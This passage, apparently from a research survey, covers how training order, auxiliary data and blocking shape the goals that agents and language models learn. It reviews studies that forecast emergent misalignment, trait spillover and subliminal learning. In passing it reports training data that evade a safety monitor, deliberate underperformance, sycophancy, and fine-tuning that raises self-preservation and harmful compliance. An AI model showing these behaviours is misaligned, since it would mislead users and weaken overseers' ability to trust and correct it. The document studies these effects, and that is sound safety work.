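Shape usually outweighed colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects. But the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, so the same colour can outweigh one shape but not another. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Goals from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross favoured crosses, but it also still favoured blue objects and diamonds, which the second stage did not reward. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise similar agents that had never trained on them.

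Training also strengthened an agent's existing preference for one feature, and that preference blocked it from learning to value a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already reach the red cross by going for red, so it had little left to learn. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

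Reversing the stages can change the final goal because of blocking. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Order had no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a method that predicts an agent's choices from a description of its training. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w, as many as there are colours and shapes. These are the latent variables. The value of an object is

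V = φ · Sw

where φ marks the object's features with ones and all others with zeros. The saliency matrix S sets how quickly an agent comes to value each feature, and how far training on one feature changes the value of another. In a maze with objects A and B, the predicted probability of reaching A first is

P(A) = e^V(A) / (1 + e^V(A) + e^V(B))

The 1 in the denominator represents the chance of reaching neither.

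The method then simulates training on these ten numbers. If p is the probability of reaching the goal, it adjusts w in small steps to increase

J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The second term is largest at p = 0.5, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. A larger τ makes the agent less reliable. For a two-stage agent, the second simulation starts from the w that the first one produced. Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to the agents' choices: τ, the entries of S and a starting value for w. All the agents share these numbers.

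Without a distractor, J stops increasing when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The settings of w that give the goal this value form a hyperplane, which is a flat surface in ten dimensions. Training moves w to that surface by the shortest route:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the value the goal still lacks. If an earlier stage has made the goal valuable, the numerator is small and the second stage changes little. This is how the method reproduces blocking. With two stages, w moves to one surface and then to the other.

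### A two-stage example

Take a simplified version in which features do not affect one another and every value starts at zero. Suppose training stops when the goal's value reaches 6, and the agent comes to value crosses twice as fast as red or diamonds. (In the fitted model, the speeds were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds.)

1. The agent trains on a red diamond. The two features share the 6 points equally, so red and diamond are each worth 3.
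2. The agent trains on a red cross, which is already worth 3 because it is red. The missing 3 points split one to two, which raises red to 4 and cross to 2.

The table compares this agent with others. The last column shows each agent's choice between a diamond and a cross in a colour it does not value, excluding attempts that reach neither.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
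| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 4 | Cross, 98% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 4 | 3 | 2 | Diamond, 73% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 4 | 2 | 4 | Cross, 88% |
| Both together | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No preference |

Training on the red diamond first blocks learning about the cross, which ends up worth 2 instead of 4. Reversing the stages reverses the agent's preference. When the agent trains on both goals together, its values have to satisfy both red + diamond = 6 and red + cross = 6. Alternating between the goals in short periods would gradually lead to the same values. If the goals shared no feature, each stage would change different values and the order would not matter.

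### How accurate the predictions are

Brown and Young tested the method on agents they had not used for fitting, including some trained in ways that the fitted agents were not. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' actual and predicted choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Method | Held-out agents | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
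|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Giving every outcome an equal chance | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method predicted two-stage agents' preferences fairly well when fitted only to one-stage agents. When fitted to all the agents, it identified the preferred object in 87.7 percent of pairs with a clear preference, or 79.0 percent excluding attempts that reached neither object.

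However, ignoring the order of the stages reduced accuracy only slightly, by less than the standard error on held-out agents. Knowing what the first stage contained therefore matters much more than knowing that it came first. One reason may be that half of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had goals with no feature in common, and order should make little difference for those agents. Brown and Young also suggest that their method may not fully capture the order effects they observed.

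The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and one random seed per agent. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it cannot represent an agent that wants red objects only if they are crosses. As in the grammar experiments, the researchers had the advantage of knowing which features to include.

### Placing an auxiliary task

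The same arithmetic can help decide where in the training order to put an auxiliary task. Suppose the target task is to reach a red diamond. The developer wants the agent to go for diamonds, and going for red is the proxy. The auxiliary task is to reach a blue diamond. All the features are equally easy to learn, and training again stops at 6. The test that separates the two goals is a choice between a green diamond and a red ring.

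| When the agent trains on the auxiliary task | Red | Diamond | Blue | Chooses the green diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| After the target task | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Alongside it | 2 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Before it | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 95% |

Training on the auxiliary task first works best because the agent already values diamonds when it starts the target task, so it learns less about red. But this order also leaves the agent with the strongest preference for blue, which the developer did not want. The same blocking effect can just as easily favor the proxy. If an earlier stage had rewarded red rings, the agent would finish the target task valuing red at 4.5 and diamonds at only 1.5.

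The order in which a network learns features may also matter within a single stage. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, 2024) found that simple features dominate early in the training of vision models, while complex ones emerge gradually. In the grocer's case, the network might fit the warehouse photographs using colour before it can detect skin texture, leaving little error to make it use texture. Training on firmness first, as in the toy model, could let the network start learning texture before colour.

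Training on both tasks together can also favour the right feature if both tasks use it. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) derives that, in a simplified type of network, a pathway shared across contexts always learns faster than one that serves only some of them. In the example, diamonds are useful in both tasks, while each colour is useful in only one.

The simplified example leaves out forgetting because its second stage never lowers the value of a feature. In the full method, if the second stage included the first goal as a distractor, simulated training would lower the values of features that only the first goal had. Larger networks often forget even without such distractors, so early placement is riskier than it appears from the table.

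### Mixing compared with separate stages

Alternating between tasks can prevent forgetting. In *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning* (2024), a network practised reasoning problems based on two different features. After one long block on each feature, it had improved only on the more recent one. With many alternating blocks of five problems, it improved on both.

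Early specialisation can also hold back later learning. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) trained small language models on English, Dutch and Chinese, either mixing the languages throughout or starting with the main one. Mixing gave the better average in all 15 comparisons. With 80 percent English, the mixed model scored 46.6 on Dutch and the staged model scored 40.8. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that models with up to a billion parameters learned English less well if they were first trained on very different text. This resembles blocking, but the researchers measured ability rather than goals, and the cause could be different.

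Training in stages can work better than mixing the data, depending on the measure. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) taught models to reason in the language of the prompt. Models that learned to reason in English first and then in other languages reasoned in the prompt's language most often on unfamiliar inputs, but they gave fewer correct answers than models trained on everything at once.

Order can matter even when the examples are identical. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on definitions and critiques of research methods, then tested it on questions that required combining two pieces of evidence. The model scored 9.6 points higher when the definitions came last than when they came first, and 7.8 points higher than when the two datasets were shuffled. The team had predicted that the more helpful dataset should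 always come last. Of the four other pairs for which they recorded a prediction, three showed no clear effect and one showed the opposite effect, by 5.5 points.

They also found that the advantage of putting definitions last grew to 15.1 points when they kept the learning rate constant. Developers usually lower it during training, so later examples cause smaller changes to the model. An auxiliary dataset placed last may have little effect simply because the learning rate is low by then.

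Separate stages might also let a model treat auxiliary data as a special case. *Fresh in memory* (2025) took a model fine-tuned in two stages and trained it to report which stage an item came from, which it did correctly for 79.8 percent of new items. The paper does not show that models use this information in ordinary operation. If they did, a model could learn one rule for the auxiliary stage and keep another for the target task. Shuffling the two datasets together would remove the cue that separates the stages.

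### Early and late data in language models

Evidence on when to add alignment data is mixed, and it mostly concerns how models behave on safety tests, not which of two rules they learn from ambiguous data. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, make the strongest case for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant judged the text by a written constitution. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the comments throughout pretraining and another only at the end, then fine-tuned both in the same way.

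On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one. The late model did no better than a model without comments. The gap was only about 4 points in a smaller model with less pretraining, so it may grow with scale. But the benefit on the dilemmas depended on fine-tuning data written in the same style as the comments, so early data may need a matching later stage, as the midtraining documents did.

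Adding the comments late worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) also found an advantage for late data. They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text, then gave both versions identical fine-tuning. The two versions scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. Yet the same preference training then reduced refusals by 32.2 points in the web version and only 24.0 points in the safety version.

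Lu and colleagues trained models on safety text and web text in both orders to test whether position mattered. The safety text protected refusals only when it came last. Even then, the protection nearly vanished when the safety text was a tiny fraction of all the pretraining text, so a short late stage may do little for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found no single best time to introduce safety data, even for teaching models to refuse harmful requests. It may therefore be too simple to say that values need early data and refusals need late data. The team introduced safety data at the start of pretraining, 20 percent of the way through, or 60 percent of the way through. With ordinary text generation, the two later starts often gave the safest models, even though those models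 had seen less safety data. Starting at the beginning was best when the team generated text with a search method that discards continuations the model associates with unsafe text.

The best order may also depend on whether a developer wants the model to perform well immediately or after further training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, divided a fixed amount of music text between pretraining and a later music stage, then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Moving more of the music text into pretraining made models worse at it right after the music stage, but better at it after the chemistry stage. The best results came from using some music text in each stage, whereas *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) advises adding specialised data as early as possible.

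The effects of early data can still fade, as happened with the trading-charter documents under reinforcement learning. When Minder and colleagues continued training their finished models on chemistry, all the models made worse choices on the dilemmas, though those given the safety data early still did better than the others. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Repeating 3,000 of the original safety examples alongside 60,000 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2 percent and restored most of the performance on the dilemmas.

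## Predicting the effect of training data before training

A developer choosing auxiliary data has to predict what each candidate dataset will do. Brown and Young could do this for maze agents because they knew all the relevant features in advance, but nobody has a list of such features for a language model. Researchers have tried to predict the effects of training from other evidence, such as the text of a dataset, a model's internal activity or results from other models. Most of them have predicted whether training will make a model misbehave, not which of two rules it will learn from ambiguous data, but their work is the closest evidence available.

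### Forecasting failures from a dataset

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a particular failure mode, such as sycophancy or power-seeking. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten of the datasets each contain examples of one bad habit in one subject, such as flattering users who ask for business advice, and the examples are subtle enough to get past an AI safety monitor. Six contain ordinary factual questions and answers. The rest come from two real fine-tuning datasets, and most of these have bad examples mixed in.

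To find out which failures emerged, the team fine-tuned the models and tested them on 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, each with one misaligned option. They counted a failure as emerging if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often than before fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning usually caused. They then tested forecasters on the five strongest models and on held-out datasets. Failures emerged in 22 percent of these 426 cases.

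The main score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting itself | 0.45 |
| 17 leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
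| An open model fine-tuned on earlier results | 0.68 |
| Leading models that also saw how weaker models turned out after the same training | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| A formula that combines four signals | 0.80 |

All four signals are available before anyone trains the target model:

- The base rate, α, is how often this failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- Coherence, γ, is how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode. One language model samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a report, and another turns the report into a score.
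- Breadth, B, is the highest coherence score that the dataset gets for any failure mode.
- Prior tendency, b, is how often the target model already picks the misaligned option.

Breadth draws on the persona account of emergent misalignment, and it had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged.

The team rescales each signal so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The forecast is then

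P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

When every signal is average, P is 12 percent. If γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, P rises to 48 percent, and if α is also one standard deviation above average, P rises to 71 percent. γ and B nearly always rise together, so the formula cannot cleanly separate their effects, and the minus sign in front of γ does not mean that coherent bad data are safer. The formula works just as well without γ.

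The formula's probabilities are also fairly accurate. Its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, was 0.134 (lower is better). Always forecasting 22 percent would score about 0.17 on these cases. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four signals in its prompt, it ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always forecasting 22 percent.

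### What a warning is worth

The four-signal forecaster was right 69.7 percent of the time on a version of the test set in which half the cases went wrong. The table shows how it would perform in use on 1,000 cases, assuming that 22 percent go wrong and that it is right 70 percent of the time both on those cases and on the rest.

| | Forecaster warns | Forecaster gives the all-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
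| Failure emerges | 154 | 66 | 220 |
| No failure | 234 | 546 | 780 |
| Total | 388 | 612 | 1,000 |

About 40 percent of the warnings would be correct, and about 89 percent of the all-clears. A developer who trusted every dataset would be right 78 percent of the time, so an all-clear roughly halves the risk of failure, from 22 to 11 percent. If only 5 percent of cases went wrong, just 11 percent of the warnings would be correct. At this level of accuracy, a warning justifies inspecting a dataset or running a small trial, but not throwing the data away. The developer would still have to test the trained model, because 66 of the 220 failures would be missed.

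The overall AUROC understates how hard it is to choose between datasets, because a forecaster can raise it by predicting which failure modes are common. The base rate alone reaches 0.71 overall, but its AUROC within any one failure mode is exactly 0.50 because it is the same for every dataset. Within failure modes, the full forecaster scored 0.79, compared with 0.70 for a version that did not use the data and could only distinguish between models, so reading the data clearly helps. But a developer choosing data for one model and one failure mode would have to rely entirely on the scores from reading the data, because α and b are the same for every candidate.

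### Filtering data by forecast

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean datasets. The forecaster predicted which failure modes a dataset would cause, and a language model deleted examples that showed them. In a mixture with known bad examples, the model found more of them with the forecasts than without, but it still missed 79 percent of the coding answers in which the assistant deliberately gave less help than it could.

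This procedure removed 244 of the 1,000 chats taken from UltraChat, a public dataset. As a control, the team deleted 244 chats at random instead. The table shows how much fine-tuning increased how often the model chose misaligned options, in percentage points, averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Target model | No filtering | Filtering by forecast | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
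| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering the training data by forecast worked better than leaving it unfiltered for all three models, but for GPT-4.1, deleting data at random worked even better. Most of these differences are tiny. In open-ended conversations, GPT-4.1 did not behave clearly better with filtering than without it.

Ordinary chats may contain little that needs removing. When the team made a tenth of the examples sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the increase in misaligned choices by 26 percent in Qwen3.5-4B and 59 percent in Nemotron. Even so, a forecast about a whole dataset does not reliably show which examples to delete.

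### How training one trait changes others

Auxiliary data that teach a desirable trait may also change other traits, an effect called spillover. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover for 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and self-preservation, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They raised each trait in four ways: with a system prompt that asked for it, with eight examples in the prompt, by fine-tuning on 50 examples, and by reinforcement learning that rewarded it. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (only pretrained) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but did not use every method on every model.

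Another language model scored the responses for each trait from 0 to 100. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = (average logit of B after raising A − average logit of B before) / σ_B

The logit of a score s is log[q / (1 − q)], where q = (s + 0.5)/101. Using logits spreads out scores near 0 and 100, where a small difference can matter a lot. σ_B is the standard deviation of B's logits. If every score for B rose from 50 to 80 and σ_B were 2, the spillover would be about 0.68. The side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the change in the trait the team was trying to raise.

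The team then compared ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with spillover from fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same data | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait | 0.42 |
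| Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts | About 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

The average effect of training on other traits predicted spillover as well as system prompts did, even though it doesn't depend on which trait the developer is training. Much of the spillover must therefore come from fine-tuning in general. In Qwen3.5-9B, this general effect made the model more like its base version. The model refused fewer harmful requests and showed less concern for the user, as if fine-tuning on almost anything undid some of its earlier training.

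Knowing about drift helps a developer decide which behaviours to retest, but not which auxiliary dataset to choose, because it predicts nearly the same result for all of them. Choosing a dataset requires ranking the candidates by their effect on a particular trait. Hunter and colleagues found that the predictions from human psychology did this fairly well for narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.71. The ranking for self-preservation was useless, with a correlation of −0.14. A developer would therefore need to know in advance whether the predictions work for the kind of trait they want to influence.

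### Good traits with bad side effects

Fine-tuning for some traits that sound harmless also raised harmful traits in all three models. Fine-tuning a model to claim to be sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 on the spillover scale. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Training in virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56.

Training models to cooperate had the opposite effects to those predicted from human psychology. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable and caring, but the models became less so. The examples may also have taught them to go along with whatever a user wanted, though this would not explain why they became more punitive. A developer who chose "cooperation" as an auxiliary task because it sounds prosocial would have made some models more dangerous.

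A developer who wants auxiliary tasks that reduce power-seeking can rarely find them by fine-tuning another model to seek power and seeing which good traits decline. This method requires spillover to work equally in both directions, and with fine-tuning it rarely does. Training a model to be honest and humble lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training it to be narcissistic lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Spillover from reinforcement learning was much more symmetrical, with a correlation of 0.56 between the effects in the two directions.

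Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also had different side effects when they targeted the same trait, with a correlation of 0.42 between them. Results from reinforcement learning on other models best predicted the side effects of reinforcement learning (0.63). A prediction that works for fine-tuning may therefore fail when a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach the same trait.

Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment with one random seed, and changing only the seed can produce very different results, as it did with the grammar models. A training example that shows cooperation also has a tone and a level of confidence, and a model can learn those too. Some of the spillover may come from these incidental features, and better-written examples might avoid it.

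### Asking a model to predict its own training

So far, models have been poor at predicting how training would change them. Hunter and colleagues asked each of their models whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. They asked directly, after having the model think about personas, and with five training examples in place of the trait's name. The models predicted the direction of change correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

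In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, self-prediction had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The target models were weaker than the leading models that made the other forecasts and may just have been worse at forecasting, so this result does not prove that models lack useful knowledge of themselves.

Researchers' current theories of how models generalize apparently add little to what a strong language model would guess. Hunter and colleagues had Opus 5.5 make forecasts under several theories, for example that fine-tuning teaches surface style, or that it shifts the assistant's persona. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly beat telling the model to follow its intuition.

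### Predictions from internal activity

Reading a dataset cannot help if the text has no visible sign of what it will teach. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. For example, a model can come to favour pandas after training on text that never mentions them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such effects from the model's internal activity:

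1. Run the original model on each training example and record its activity at the last token, in every layer.
2. Average these records over the n examples, which gives h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ for each layer.
3. Ask the original model the test questions while adding αh to its activity.
4. Count how often the unwanted preference appears in its answers.

The number α sets how strongly the data influence the answers. The method doesn't change any parameters, so it took about 10 to 27 percent of the computing time of fine-tuning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

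| Preference taught by the data | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method found a signal in data where keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing. Its predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, but the other two were far off. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it predicted that 23.2 percent of answers would name pandas, but the actual figure was 63.4 percent.

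This method would have trouble ranking datasets correctly, which a method can do even if it underestimates every effect. It predicted almost the same increase for Reagan as for pandas (12.6 and 12.4 points), while the real increases were 89.0 and 16.6 points. It also predicted that the preference for New York would rise, but that preference nearly disappeared.

The choice of α may explain that last error. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and, in their safety tests, used the highest predicted rate rather than the one closest to the true rate. Setting α to 0 reproduces the original model, so this search can never predict a decrease. A developer looking for auxiliary data that would suppress a proxy needs to predict decreases.

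Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, used internal activity to predict which values change together. They trained four base models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, by fine-tuning and separately by direct preference optimization. They then put the models in situations where two values conflicted. If a is how strongly a model supported a value before training and a′ is how strongly it did afterwards, the effect is

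G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if support rose, and (a′ − a)/a if it fell

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives +0.5, because it closes half the remaining gap, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

For each value, the team calculated a vector, the difference between the model's average activity on responses that followed the value and on responses that opposed it. They predicted that training on one value would strengthen another if the two vectors pointed in similar directions. These predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 when the team compared written descriptions of the values instead. Values that sound related therefore don't necessarily change together, so it is risky to choose auxiliary data by the name of the trait it teaches, as the cooperation result also suggests.

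Comparing two vectors gives the same result in either order, so it cannot represent one-way effects. The best possible score with this restriction would still have been about 0.89, so the restriction is not the main problem here.

The vectors were also useful for choosing values that fit together. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. Models whose values had more similar vectors were more likely to stick to those values after the team added a response to the conversation that violated them. The correlation was 0.43, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.12 when the team judged similarity from the descriptions.

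Measuring a model's activity on the actual training data may work better than using general examples of each value. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how preference training would change the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with a correlation of 0.74. Their longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), also reports that comparing texts worked surprisingly well for datasets that were not narrow. But the correlation of 0.74 appears to describe which values a dataset changes most, rather than which of several datasets changes one value most.

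### Tracing misalignment to individual examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. A common formula is

influence of an example = −(gradient of the behaviour)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on that example)

The formula estimates how a behaviour would change if the example counted slightly more in training. The behaviour is expressed as a number, such as how misaligned the model's answers are, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Without H, the formula is much like the look-ahead affinity score, with the behaviour in place of the second task's loss.

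Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They scored every example, removed some and retrained, using 12 runs for each comparison.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
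| None, or a random 20 percent | About 45% |
| The 20 percent with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20 percent with the least influence | Almost 55% |

The team also split the data into ten equal groups by influence score and trained a model on each. Misalignment generally rose from the lowest-scoring group to the highest. The most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points less. A safety classifier that read only the text could also rank the examples, but less well. Comparing the directions of the two gradients, without H, worked nearly as well as the full method.

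*Concept Influence* (2026) also validated its influence scores by filtering and retraining, and likewise found that some examples of the same kind of bad data do more harm than others.

Paulo and colleagues used the scores to change the outcome, which is stronger evidence than a correlation alone. But they did not predict the effect before training, because they needed answers from an already misaligned model to calculate the behaviour's gradient. A developer could use the scores to improve the next training run, but only after an earlier run had produced a misaligned model.

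Borrowing scores from another model only partly avoids this. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models was generally less effective than using OLMo's own, and on career and educational advice, two models' scores were sometimes negatively correlated. Hunter and colleagues found, however, that the side effects of whole datasets were similar across models. Different models may therefore learn roughly the same things from a dataset, but from different examples.

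To steer generalization, the developer could replace misalignment in the formula with the score on a separating test. The formula would then rank auxiliary examples by how much they push the model towards the intended rule. Nobody has tested this, and the scores could miss changes that happen later in training, as affinity scores can.

### Ranking auxiliary datasets by their effect on a rule

The methods need very different information, and their results are not directly comparable.

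| Method | What it needs | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-signal forecast | The dataset, results from earlier training runs and the target model's answers | Whether a failure will emerge | AUROC 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning other models | The dataset and other models to train | Size of spillover | Correlation 0.71 |
| System prompt | A description of the trait | Size of spillover | Correlation 0.58 |
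| Value vectors | Examples for and against each value, and access to the model's activity | Effect of one value on another | Correlation 0.45 |
| Adding the data's average activity | The dataset and access to the model's activity | How often a behaviour will appear | Direction right for three of four preferences, but size often wrong |
| Data attribution | A model already trained on the data | Which examples matter most | Confirmed by retraining |

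None of them has yet ranked auxiliary datasets by how well they lead a model to an intended rule. The tests all measure the effect of a dataset on its own. In steering, the target data stay the same and the developer wants to know how adding a second dataset will change the result. That effect may depend on how the two datasets interact, as it did for some models trained on the cheese chats and documents. A forecaster that judged each dataset separately would miss the interaction.

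The effect of training data also depends on the model's state. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. Three of the four signals in the best forecaster are the same for every target model, so it would give nearly the same forecast for all of these copies. Because results also vary between seeds, a good forecast should give the probability that the model learns the intended rule.

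Trying out each candidate dataset on a smaller model currently looks more promising than any forecast based on the data alone. Trials on other models gave the best predictions of spillover, and in the forecasting benchmark, results from just one weaker model provided most of the benefit of using other models' results. However, a small model may not respond as a large one would. For example, a trial on the smallest Gemma model would have ruled out the trading-charter documents that worked in a larger one.
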